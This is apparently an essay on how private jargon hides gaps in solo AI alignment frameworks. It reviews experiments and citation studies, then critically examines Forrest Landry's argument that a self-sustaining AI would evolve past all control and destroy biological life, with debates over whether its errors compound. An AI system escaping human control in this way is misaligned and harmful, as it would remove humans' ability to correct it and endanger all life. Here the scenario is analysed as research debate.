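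The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who typed out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, by about half as much as those of the people who had explained something. In the third, 264 people rated their knowledge of a mix of devices, natural events and political questions, and trying to explain one subject also lowered their ratings for others. Participants who had tried to explain a zipper, for example, then reported knowing less about how snow forms.

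A researcher who feels less sure of "coherent" after trying to explain it hasn't shown that the word is faulty. She might have felt the same after explaining a zipper, and part of her loss of confidence might have come from answering the same question twice. Her written explanation is much better evidence than the feeling, because she or a colleague can check it for missing steps. Yudkowsky's "taboo your words" procedure produces such an explanation.

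Specialists may have the illusion too, because *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites reports of it in experts as well as novices. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argued that people understand the world in much less detail than they think, and that they make up for this partly by relying on what others know. A solo researcher can't do that with her own framework, because nobody else has studied it. She is its leading expert only for that reason, and nobody else has tested her expertise.

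These experiments give some support to the claim that frameworks contain gaps their authors have missed. They don't show that private vocabulary is the cause, because people overestimated their understanding of zippers even though "zipper" is a standard term.

### Circular explanations with jargon in them

Readers could catch what the author missed, unless they can't see it through the vocabulary either. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 participants, who were not chosen for scientific training. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. A complete one was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, whose discharges the material absorbs and re-emits as visible light.

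The researchers then put jargon into the explanations, either by adding phrases such as "charged leptons collide" or by replacing ordinary words with them. Separate groups of more than 700 people rated circular, minimal and complete explanations. The table gives the change in average rating from the version without jargon.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing words |
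|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. The rise of 0.68 is a little over a third of a standard deviation of the individual ratings. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made the better ones harder to understand.

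Cruz and Lombrozo suspected that people noticed the gap in a circular explanation and assumed that the jargon filled it. They asked 1,014 participants how many gaps each explanation had. People saw fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this accounted statistically for more than half of the appeal that jargon added. Jargon also made the writers of complete explanations look more like experts, but it did not make those explanations more satisfying. This is evidence against a rival theory that jargon appeals to people simply because it makes the writer look like an expert.

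In another experiment, with 509 people, the researchers used invented terms, such as "dryholysis" instead of "hydrolysis", and these still made the circular explanations more satisfying. The same thing happened when 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts.

Of these experiments, this series most directly supports the claim that private terms hide gaps. Participants could spot a circular explanation in plain words but were less likely to do so when it included an invented term. Cruz and Lombrozo don't consider the readers irrational. When a text mentions hydrolysis, a layperson can reasonably treat the word as a placeholder for what chemists know about it. With a private term, only the author could have that knowledge, and she may be treating the term as a placeholder too.

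Two simple exercises each cut the effect roughly in half. In one experiment, 1,026 people tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only from a complete explanation. Based on the published coefficients, the advantage of jargon in circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another experiment, 512 people wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

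In the second exercise, 374 participants wrote good explanations. Only 22.3% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. Another 421 people then rated the explanations, and preferred those that kept the jargon to those based on jargon-free texts. Explanations that left out the original jargon scored about the same as those based on jargon-free texts.

This resembles a translation test. The extra appeal disappeared when the terms were removed, which fits the claim that frameworks fail when translated. The comparison is imperfect because the writers chose whether to keep the jargon, and those who kept it may have been better writers in other respects.

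### A meaningless equation

Many alignment researchers have technical degrees and may be harder to impress than the general public. Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and thought his new colleagues were often too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market and paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Most had a master's degree and 12% had a doctorate.

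They read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of people with a criminal record. Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. He adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

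Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100, and on average they rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher. The difference varied by field. The 84 people with degrees in humanities or social science rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 from other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 16 medical graduates rated it 3.0 points higher, but they were too few for that to mean much.

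Participants who had read over a hundred research reports were no less impressed by the equation than those who had read a few dozen. Technical training may have made people less susceptible, though Eriksson acknowledged that something else about the scientists could explain the difference. His result also doesn't prove that the scientists were immune. With 69 people and such varied ratings, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the equation could still have raised their ratings by three points.

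An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave laypeople, neuroscience students and neuroscience experts short explanations of psychological findings, and included irrelevant facts about the brain in some of the explanations. According to Eriksson's summary, non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant facts, while experts found them no better or even worse.

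Both studies support the claim that unfamiliar terms hide gaps, at least from readers without the relevant training, but the readers who were not misled already knew the language. A mathematician can see that the symbols in an equation are undefined, and a neuroscientist can tell that a fact about the brain is irrelevant. No reader starts with that kind of training in a private vocabulary. Technical readers may be good at spotting gaps in a framework written in undefined equations but much worse at spotting them in one written in words like "anchor", which seem to need no definition.

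### Paid volunteers and busy researchers

These experiments measured volunteers' opinions of texts they had to read, not whether they would choose to read them. Eriksson's participants accepted payment to judge two abstracts, and Cruz and Lombrozo's rated explanations short enough to read in seconds. A researcher on a forum decides whether to begin a text that may take 60 hours, and she can stop at any point. Meaningless terms can therefore raise a text's ratings in an experiment even if, as defenders of solo researchers complain, nobody reads their obscure frameworks. Jargon might put off most readers and impress the few who stay, which would leave the author with a small and uncritical audience, but these experiments can't confirm that.

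"Charged leptons" and equations have the prestige of physics and mathematics, and "dryholysis" looks like a chemistry term. An unknown author's private terms may have no prestige at all, and experienced readers may even hold them against her. The participants in these studies also didn't spend months learning a framework. Doing so could help a reader notice a circular definition, or it could make the reader reluctant to admit that the time was wasted.

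The experiments also do not show why an author uses obscure terms. She may want to look impressive, or she may have forgotten that the terms are obscure. The tapping game shows that people can be badly misunderstood while trying their best to be clear, so a reader should not infer bad faith from unreadable writing.

A better test would use alignment arguments and people who can judge them. An experimenter could take twenty short arguments, remove a necessary premise from ten, and write each one in both private and standard terms. Forty researchers would each get half an hour per argument and see only one version of it. If readers found the missing premise 70% of the time in the standard versions and 30% of the time in the private ones, that would be direct evidence that private terms make gaps harder to find. The ten intact arguments would show how often readers of each version reported a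 gap that wasn't there, which matters just as much to an author whose idea is sound. Letting half of the readers send the author one question would show how far a single reply can make up for the private terms.

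## Publication statistics on rare terms, citations and neglected ideas

Researchers choose what to read, and the papers they cite are a partial record of those choices. Several teams have used these records to study how papers full of rare terms fare, how often newly coined terms are reused, and how many ideas go unnoticed for decades. Nearly all of them counted peer-reviewed papers in other fields, such as cave science, medicine and psychology. Most alignment posts have not been peer reviewed, and forum readers respond with votes and comments more than with citations, so applying these figures to alignment is an inference.

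### Rare terms and citations

Cave research attracts geologists, zoologists, anthropologists and ecologists, who all bring their own terms. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 cave research papers. Martínez collected about 1,500 terms, such as "polje" and "vuggy", from the glossaries of caving books and review studies, and Mammola then wrote a program to calculate the share of words in each title and abstract that were on the list (Kornei, 2021, *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*).

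Papers with a larger share of jargon received fewer citations, adjusted for the paper's age. None of the papers with more than 450 citations used a listed term in the title, and almost all of them had abstracts with less than 1% jargon.

Noichl (2021) estimated the effect of rare title words on citations in philosophy in *Jargon for Trouble*, an unreviewed weekend project that he asked others to check. He scored the titles of 64,813 articles published between 2000 and mid-2020 by how common their words are in general English. Ten-year-old papers with plainer titles had about 0.92 more citations than those with rarer words, which is about 14% of the 6.45 citations that the average paper of that age had.

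Other estimates are much smaller. According to a model discussed in Retraction Watch's *Papers with simpler abstracts are cited more, study suggests* (2016), doubling the frequency of the typical word in an abstract is associated with only 0.74% more citations.

A commenter suggested to Noichl that weak papers might use more jargon and earn fewer citations because they are weak. Noichl compared the 20 journals that philosophers had ranked highest in a poll with the rest, and found that the typical title word in the top journals was about 20% rarer. If jargon were mainly a cover for poor work, one would expect title words in the top journals to be more common.

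A paper's subject is a more serious confound. Suppose that 1,000 researchers study cave paintings and 100 study one kind of limestone valley, and that each has a 2% chance of citing any given paper on their own subject. A paper about paintings then gets 20 citations on average, and a paper about valleys gets two. If the valley papers contain more jargon, jargon will seem to reduce citations by 18 per paper, even though it deterred nobody from citing them. A fair test would compare valley papers that use a lot of jargon with valley papers that use little.

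Noichl thought the citation gap could come from narrow subjects, from titles and abstracts that discourage readers, or from both, and did not think his data could settle it. A solo researcher who writes about whether AI systems will accept correction has a narrow vocabulary but a subject that interests many people. The gap is therefore evidence about her own prospects only if difficult titles and abstracts explain at least part of it, in which case she should expect to lose readers too.

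Some counts suggest the opposite. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compares the features of abstracts with citations across several disciplines. Following half of the usual writing advice, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. The paper compared each abstract's length with what was typical for the same journal, which should remove some of the differences between subjects. Kornei also reports that David Markowitz analysed nearly 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation and found that those with fewer common words in their abstracts tended to receive more money.

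These results can all be true. A long abstract contains more words for a search engine to match and more findings to cite, so shortening it could reduce citations even if jargon does too. An agency's reviewers, like the volunteers in the experiments, have to read what they are given. Expensive kinds of research may also happen to use rarer words. And a specialist term may put off outsiders while helping insiders see that a paper is relevant to them, so its overall effect depends on how many there are of each. A private term can put off outsiders without this benefit, because no group of readers already knows it.

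Neither Noichl's method nor the cave researchers' would detect the framework built on "coherent", "anchor" and "drift". The cave terms came from glossaries, so they were already defined for other people and standard among specialists. Noichl's method would score the framework as plain English. One of his readers objected that philosophers often use ordinary words such as "free" and "valid" in special senses, which gives people an illusion of understanding. Noichl replied that most people who hear an argument called "invalid" at least grasp that it is a criticism. But partly understanding a suggestive name such as "anchor" can itself mislead people.

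### How often other papers reuse a coined term

Acronyms are easier to count than other coined terms because a computer can recognise them by their capital letters. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, searched 24.9 million titles and 18.2 million abstracts of health and medical papers from 1950 to 2019. They counted a word as an acronym if at least half of its characters were capitals, and found 1,112,345 different acronyms. Of these, 30% appeared once and another 49% appeared between two and ten times. About 2,000, or 0.2%, appeared more than 10,000 times.

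They also found that 11% of the acronyms reappeared in a different paper in the same journal within a year of their first use. The rate was 17% for two-character acronyms and 8% for those with five or more characters. New acronyms have taken longer to reappear since about 1965, although the number of acronyms in abstracts rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019.

Learning a new term helps a reader each time the term comes up again. If private terms were reused as often as these acronyms, a reader who learned 20 of them could expect to see about two again in the same journal within a year.

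The 11% figure is only a rough guide to how often other people adopt a term. It may be too high, because Barnett and Doubleday looked for reuse in different papers without requiring different authors, and people reuse their own acronyms. It may also be too low, because they did not search the main text of papers or look in other journals. Staying within one journal was reasonable, since "ED" means emergency department to some doctors and eating disorder to others.

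Unlike an acronym, a private term may be the only name its concept has, so the concept can disappear if nobody reuses the term. If nobody reuses "HR", people can still write "heart rate".

Most new acronyms in medical papers failed to spread, even though medical researchers usually work in teams and referees read their papers before publication. If terms coined by solo alignment researchers also fail to spread, that would not show that working alone is the cause. To test this, researchers would have to compare those terms with terms coined in alignment groups. For each phrase that an author introduces and defines on a forum, they could check whether anyone else had used it within a year, in the same sense and without quoting the author.

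### Psychology's unused measures

Psychologists study constructs, which are qualities such as self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can do something), and measure them with tests and questionnaires. *A Fragmented Field*, by Farid Anvari and colleagues, combines two large databases to track constructs and measures over thirty years. It reports that psychologists publish thousands of new ones every year, use most of the measures very few times, and are moving further from agreement on which to use. Davies and Pickett, in an article on behavioural economics, cite the study's findings that psychologists have published 43,000 new measures since 1993 and that 53% of these have never been used outside the paper that introduced them. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) reports that the number of constructs in work psychology has more than doubled since 2013.

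Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) found in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* that most measures are used only once or twice. The names of these tests are also an unreliable guide to what they measure. The paper reports 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. A solo researcher risks the jangle fallacy whenever she coins a term for something that already has a name.

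Different names for the same thing also make work hard to find. Health researchers use many terms for "knowledge translation", which means getting research findings into practice. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* reports no consistent usage across a large collection of articles on it, and points out that search methods depend on a limited number of recognisable terms. For the same reason, *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, recommends using the most common terms in the related literature. Someone who searches for "goal stability" will not find a post that refers to the same idea only as "anchors", so the idea can go unread.

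The amount of fragmentation varies within psychology. The online supplement to *A fragmented field* gives a figure for each subfield called Hill-Shannon diversity, which is the number of equally popular tests that would produce the same spread of use. If *pᵢ* is the share of all uses that goes to test *i*, then

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

If one of eleven tests accounts for 90% of use and the other ten for 1% each, *D* is about 1.7. Cognitive psychology has a *D* of 132, health and clinical psychology 499, and personality and social psychology 919. A subfield may score higher just because it has more studies, so these figures don't show which subfields are more disciplined or careful. But Elson and colleagues note that almost all of the widely used tests come from clinical psychology. Clinicians may have settled on them because they need to compare patients' scores with other people's.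 If so, alignment researchers might agree on terms sooner if they needed to compare results.

Elson and colleagues think all this variety prevents psychologists from building on one another's work, and want journals to require evidence that a new measure is not redundant. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, arguing that researchers often need to adapt a test to a new language or age group, and that competing theories of psychopathy, for example, need different tests. They expect psychologists to drop most new measures quickly or keep them for special purposes, while a few become widely used. On this view, a low rate of reuse is a normal result of trying many measures and keeping the best.

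Their strongest example is general mental ability, which has an unusually large number of tests. The scores agree closely, and this agreement convinced psychologists that the tests measure something real. Solo researchers could make a similar case for having many frameworks, but only if others can compare them. Researchers can compare two intelligence tests by giving both to the same 200 people and checking whether the scores agree. To compare two definitions of a "coherent" AI system this way, they would first need both authors to explain how to tell whether a system is coherent.

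### Ideas recognised late or never

In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies science quantitatively, called papers that attract few or no citations for years and then suddenly become popular "sleeping beauties". According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, he set thresholds for how long a paper slept, how many citations it received during that time and how many it received in the four years afterwards. About 0.01% of the papers published in a given year met them.

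Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, objected that such estimates depend heavily on arbitrary thresholds. They scored 22 million papers from more than a century using a measure without thresholds. They found no clear line between sleeping beauties and other papers, and late recognition was more common than earlier studies had suggested. Co-author Alessandro Flammini says in the IU Bloomington Newsroom that more work is needed to discover what triggers late recognition.

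A paper's recognition can be delayed for reasons other than its wording. CNetS, the research centre where the team worked, points out that a paper on a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when its authors already have a strong reputation. One famous sleeping beauty is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which used the standard mathematics of the subject. Niels Bohr published a reply the same year, so physicists can know about a paper that is rarely cited.

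Ke's coauthor Filippo Radicchi told ZME Science that for about 80% of the top sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Perhaps those disciplines had no use for the idea until later, or could not understand it until somebody explained it in their own terms. Ke and colleagues did not measure vocabulary, so their results fit both explanations equally well.

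These studies can count only the ideas that people eventually noticed. A proof such as Kurt Heegner's, which mathematicians accepted after a long delay, enters the record because somebody went back to it. We would know of ten such ideas whether people had rediscovered 10% of 100 stranded ideas or 1% of 1,000, so we can't infer the rate of rediscovery from the number of late successes.

Counting uncited papers would not show how many good ideas have been neglected, because most of those papers may deserve their neglect. Radicchi told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years will probably never get any, but this forecast does not measure the paper's value.

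To estimate how many good ideas are neglected, competent people would have to read a random sample of neglected texts. If a panel read 300 alignment frameworks sampled this way and found none valuable, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were valuable. At 60 hours per framework, the reading would take one person ten years full-time. The result would still not rule out the rate of one in 200 assumed earlier, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no valuable framework about 22% of the time.

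The known cases probably also underrepresent the texts that are hardest to read. Someone has to understand a neglected paper at least partly to rediscover it, and a private vocabulary makes that less likely. Another researcher may instead reach the same idea independently and publish it in standard terms. The original text may then remain uncited, and anyone counting citations would have no reason to suspect it contained anything valuable.

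## Forrest Landry's impossibility argument and its translators

Several people have translated Forrest Landry's argument about advanced AI and debated it with readers in public, which shows what happens when people try to read a difficult framework in a way that citation counts can't. Landry, a philosopher, argues that no method can keep a self-sufficient AI system compatible with human life in the long run. If he is right, alignment researchers are working on an unsolvable problem, and the only safe course is not to build such a system.

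Landry is not strictly a solo researcher, but he worked out his terms outside the field. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, describes that work as 15 years of research and hundreds of dense pages. Landry has a research assistant, and Ellen has questioned him at length and calls himself the "bridge-builder" between Landry and the field.

### The argument in plain words

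Landry and Ellen call the argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a system runs on, such as silicon chips or living cells. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of explanatory posts, limits the claim to AI systems comprehensive enough to form self-sustaining machine ecosystems. This excludes a chatbot in a data centre that people supply and repair.

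The argument is about an AI that runs its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots. It replaces its parts and rewrites its software, and some of these changes have effects that nobody planned. If one version of a control program happens to get slightly more factories built to run it, that version becomes more common, whether or not more factories are a goal of the AI as a whole. After many such changes, the system comes to favour whatever helps its parts last and multiply. Ellen's list of the conditions the hardware needs includes extreme temperatures, little oxygen or water, and toxic chemicals, which people could not survive.

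Ellen used chip factories to explain why this has not happened already. Today's factories depend on people to build, supply and run them, so a factory that harmed too many workers could not keep going. A self-sufficient AI would not need the workers, so only its own control mechanisms could prevent its side effects from killing us.

The argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting any of this. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, one of Ellen's explanations, a reader asked where the promised logical necessity was, since the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the reader was thinking of what robots might decide to do, while the argument was about physical effects that the AI usually doesn't track. The distinction is useful, but an effect isn't inevitable just because the AI doesn't track it.

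### Notes that grow fivefold

Landry's own texts are much harder to follow. He writes in a format he calls "EGS", which breaks sentences into short lines, many beginning with "where" or "that". One passage on the limits of engineering control consists of the lines "cannot simulate", "cannot detect" and "cannot correct", with a reference to a note.

After Ellen posted a text in this format, a reader complained that it had no introduction or summary and looked like someone's private notes. Ellen passed on Landry's reply that the text was indeed internal notes and that most people could not parse the format without practice. Some of the notes grow to five times their length when he turns them into ordinary prose, and he doesn't always have the time or energy to do it. He also offered to drop the unusual line breaks, given "the already high weirdness level I cannot help but carry".

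If 20 pages of notes become 100 pages of prose, four fifths of the readable version is missing from the notes. Much of that may be connecting words and examples, but some of it may be premises, and a reader who has only the notes can't tell. Ellen defended the format as a way to make each claim easier to examine, which may be true for a trained reader. The reader who complained had found another of Landry's texts easy to understand because it had sentences, paragraphs and explanations. So Landry can write for outsiders, and part of the problem was that they saw his notes first.

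### How Ellen learned the terms

Ellen was busy running research programmes when he first read a draft of Landry's. He disliked the ambiguous prose and the author's confidence, but some of the points stayed with him, and a mutual contact encouraged him to summarise the argument. Landry's comments on the summary raised new questions, so they talked for three hours. Some of the answers made sense to Ellen, but others struck him as like a "word salad" in which terms "seemed to be defined with respect to each other". Landry dismissed many follow-up questions as side issues.

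After persisting for months, Ellen decided that Landry's way of defining concepts was sensible and had seemed strange to him only because it was unfamiliar.

We would expect this if Landry's terms depend on one another but still rule things out, unlike the circular definitions in the invented framework. We might also expect it if Ellen had simply got used to the terms. We can't tell which explanation is right from his account, partly because he was by then trying to persuade others. The evidence would be stronger if he and Landry had separately applied the terms to new cases and reached the same answers.

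Ellen wrote seven summaries. By his account, each became clearer only to the few people patient enough to ask questions and paraphrase the argument back to him. He warned anyone hoping for a short, formal and intuitive summary that this was "not going to work", and advised them to spend months on the argument as he had. He also noticed that he was now in Landry's position, explaining the argument to researchers as busy and disoriented as he had once been.

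### The "crankery" exchange

Paul Christiano, one of the leading researchers Soares named, said he had read the argument lightly. He followed links to an article that compared Landry's proof to Galois theory, a branch of algebra that can show why certain problems have no solution of a given kind. He concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". In his next sentence, which a later critic left out when quoting him, he said this might reflect a blind spot of the scientific community and suggested that the next step was probably clearer explanations.

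Some of Christiano's reasons concerned language. The article claimed that it was "100% possible to know" that aligning advanced AI was "100% impossible", and he thought a claim that strong needed a very clear argument. It also grouped physics, mathematics and computer science into an "IM triple", with labels such as "pure immanent" and "applied transcendent". He could not find out what an IM triple was from the article or from Google. "IM" presumably refers to Landry's 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics*.

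Christiano's other objections would apply whatever vocabulary the article used. The article invoked Rice's theorem, which shows that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Christiano considered such results at best an allegory for the argument. The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program behaves well. He also pointed out that the long-term effects of having a child are hard to predict, yet there are socially acceptable ways to have one, and he wanted to see the step in the argument that made building an AI different.

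Ellen answered this specific objection by saying that a child needs roughly the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else, but an AI's hardware does not. Readers can examine that premise because it is in ordinary English. His reply is some evidence that even a sceptic who has read the argument only lightly can draw out a missing step.

Much of the remaining exchange was about standards of proof. Landry said he had included the "100%" phrase "by design", to identify people who cared more about social signalling than rigorous reasoning. It probably also put off some careful readers, who have good reason to distrust claims of certainty. Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard. Christiano had once written that it "feels" as though it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment, and readers had accepted this without demanding a proof. Ellen has a point, since nobody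 has proved that such misalignment can be avoided. But it was fair to ask more of Landry, because he claimed to have a proof, while Christiano had only described a feeling.

Christiano said he was "very much in the market" for an argument of this type and did not object to the conclusion itself. He asked for a link to the explicit proof, if there was one. Ellen told another commenter that Landry had formalised most of the argument, but in analytic language that would not be clear to other researchers. Ellen and Landry later stopped calling it a "proof" and wrote "formal reasoning" instead.

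### A 90% verdict

The dispute came up again in January 2024, when AI Safety Camp was short of money. A commenter suggested that one reason funders might have turned it down was that Ellen kept sharing writing by Landry that the commenter was "90% sure" was "obvious crankery", and quoted Christiano in support. Ellen asked whether his reply to Christiano had been reasonable. "I have no idea because I don't understand it," the commenter answered, adding that understanding it might mean reading Landry's work, which they would not do because it was hard to read and probably crankery.

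Because the commenter thought the work unlikely to be valuable, they didn't read what might have changed their mind. This can still be sensible under the reading-cost rule. Even if the remaining 10% were entirely the chance that the argument is valuable, it would fall short of the 15% required in the earlier example of a 60-hour framework, though it would easily justify reading a six-hour version. The verdict is less useful to third parties, because anyone who counted Christiano and the commenter as two critics would partly be counting the same few pages twice.

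In his replies, Ellen said that Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future of technology, had spent six hours discussing the argument, and that Landry had received a $170,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also asked readers to consider the remaining 5% even if they were 95% sure that the reasoning was unsound, because so much would change if alignment turned out to be impossible.

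The hours and the grant show that some informed people thought the argument deserved attention, but not that Sandberg or the fund accepted its conclusion. The appeal to the remaining 5% could equally be made for any other unread framework about human extinction. Ellen also admitted that he should not have shared some of Landry's posts, because they were unpolished and did not guide readers through the reasoning.

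In another discussion, Ellen asked a critic to read his short summary of the argument and identify any unsound premise or faulty step. The critic had looked further into Landry's work than Christiano had. They had scanned a 134-page version of the book but couldn't make sense of it, and thought several of its concrete statements sounded wrong. They found about 50 pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent, but oddly worded and far too confident. Ellen's few plain sentences led to a more useful exchange than the book did, and the critic raised a clear objection to them. Chip factories have failures all the time, but these don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. Ellen's explanation of why today's factories can't harm too many workers was his answer to this objection.

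### A summary for general readers

Roman Yen, in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, rewrote Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* for a general audience. According to this version, reactions involving silica compounds mostly need 500 to 3,000°C, while those of carbon compounds happen between −100 and 500°C. Machine life and biological life would therefore need separate environments with a barrier between them. People could not maintain the barrier against stronger machines, so the machines would have to do it, perfectly and forever. The machines would have no reason to, because people could offer them nothing of economic value. Yen tests this claim for labour, intelligence and reproduction, which the summary treats as the three basic markets.

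One reader thought Landry was at least pointing to an additional risk, but found a "massive weakness" in the summary because it showed only that people would be of no use to the AI. This restates the usual alignment problem, in which an AI not built to care about people won't care about them. The reader wanted to know why nobody could build one that did. The summary also defined an AI's "self-agency" as having no limits on its decisions, and the reader saw no strong reason to build an AI like that.

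A defender of the argument replied with a chain of definitions: alignment requires agency, agency requires energy, and taking in energy requires a metabolism, so two beings can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism. But needing energy to pursue a goal does not determine what the goal is. Museum staff share no metabolism with paint, but they keep paintings at the light and humidity levels that suit it. The defender could answer that such goals would not survive long enough under selection, and went on to claim that no form of control could fully constrain an AI's effects. The disagreement had moved from what an AI would value to whether it could keep its values.

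### Petillo's nine steps

Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, restated the argument as a numbered chain. Ellen helped edit the post to make sure that it represented the argument accurately, at least roughly. In slightly shorter form, the steps are:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that modifies itself will have effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
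3. Because of these effects, some parts of the AI will eventually act to promote growth more than the AI intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the rest.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
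8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding and eventually destroys all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

A reader can deny any one of these claims without first learning a system of terms. Petillo encouraged this by matching particular objections to steps in the argument. For example, someone who thinks side effects will never produce growth-seeking parts rejects step 3, and someone who thinks living things would outcompete machines rejects step 8.

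The plain wording also makes ambiguities easier to notice. Petillo called step 7 uncontroversial because manufacturers make silicon wafers with temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. However, they do this inside closed factories, and people live safely outside. The step is uncontroversial if "incompatible" means that people and machines cannot share a room, but the conclusion requires that they cannot share a planet, which depends on the machines' growth having no limit.

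Petillo set out only to show that the argument was plausible, and took no position on whether it was true. He reported that its core claim differed from what he had thought when he first read the sources, and that he had become less sceptical as he understood it better. Ellen had also become less sceptical. This could mean that the argument looks stronger to people who understand it, and that the sceptics had rejected a misreading of it. But people who warm to an argument are also more likely to continue studying it. Ellen wrote that dozens of AI safety people had discussed it one-on-one with him or Landry, and that most were sceptical at once and then found reasons to stop, so nobody knows what they would have thought after several more months.

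### Step 5

Several readers and Ellen agreed that step 5 was the crux. Petillo wrote that proving it was beyond the scope of his post and instead offered an intuitive case, based on the difference between a gas and three bodies in orbit. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out. When three bodies pull on one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI cannot foresee the consequences of its actions.

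However, people can sometimes control something they can't predict. Engineers can steer a spacecraft among several moving bodies by repeatedly measuring its position and firing its thrusters, without an exact forecast for the whole journey. Step 5 needs a reason why this kind of correction would fail.

One reader assumed that somebody had proved the step elsewhere and asked for a link. Ellen did not provide one, and said that his answer would sound unsatisfying. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof if it consisted of unfamiliar "squiggles on a whiteboard", and compared the difficulty to that of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He said that, in his experience, there was usually no point in going on unless the other person spent at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as he spent explaining it.

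Readers can't check a proof that they can't see, even if it is reasonable to ask them for patience with a long one. Petillo's restatement therefore has a gap at its most important step. Nobody in these exchanges settled whether Landry's notes fill that gap. The restatement still helped, because critics who had been arguing about Landry's tone and credentials could now ask for one particular piece of reasoning.

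### Whether small errors compound

Another reader accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but did not see why errors must compound until the whole system fails. Engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and they can add backups or avoid working at the limit of their abilities. A superintelligent AI ought to be better at this than people.

Petillo agreed that the conclusion does not follow if step 5 is false. He thought that the AI, unlike the engineers, would shape events across the whole world and would not depend on the living world for its survival. A technology that wrecks the environment eventually harms the people who use it, which gives them a reason to correct it, but the AI would lack this incentive.

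Ellen argued that backups and error correction work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing, whereas the AI would keep changing itself. Greater intelligence would also require more components, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. But a controller doesn't always have to examine every group. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking individual molecules, and engineers often design systems so that most components can't affect one another.

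A little algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI's departures from its intended behaviour double every month if it does nothing, that it removes a share *c* of them at each monthly check, and that one new unit of error appears each month. The total error *e* then follows

*e*(next month) = 2 × (1 − *c*) × *e*(this month) + 1.

If the AI removes 60% each month, the error levels off at five units. If it removes 40%, the error grows without limit. New errors appear every month in both cases, so steps 1 and 2 can be true whether or not the AI stays under control. That depends on whether *c* stays above one half.

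A defender of the argument can object that the AI cannot remove errors it fails to detect. If a harmful variant starts in one of a million components and doubles its share every month unnoticed, it occupies more than half of them after 19 months. A critic would reply that a variant that widespread should be easy to notice. Step 5 therefore requires a harmful change that the AI either doesn't detect until it is too late to correct, or can't correct even after detecting it. The nine steps give no reason why such a change must occur.

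One defender cited the door that came off a Boeing aircraft in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it. The defender wrote that control fails where intelligence forgot to look. The example shows that control sometimes fails, which the objector had already accepted, but the argument holds only if failures accumulate despite every later correction.

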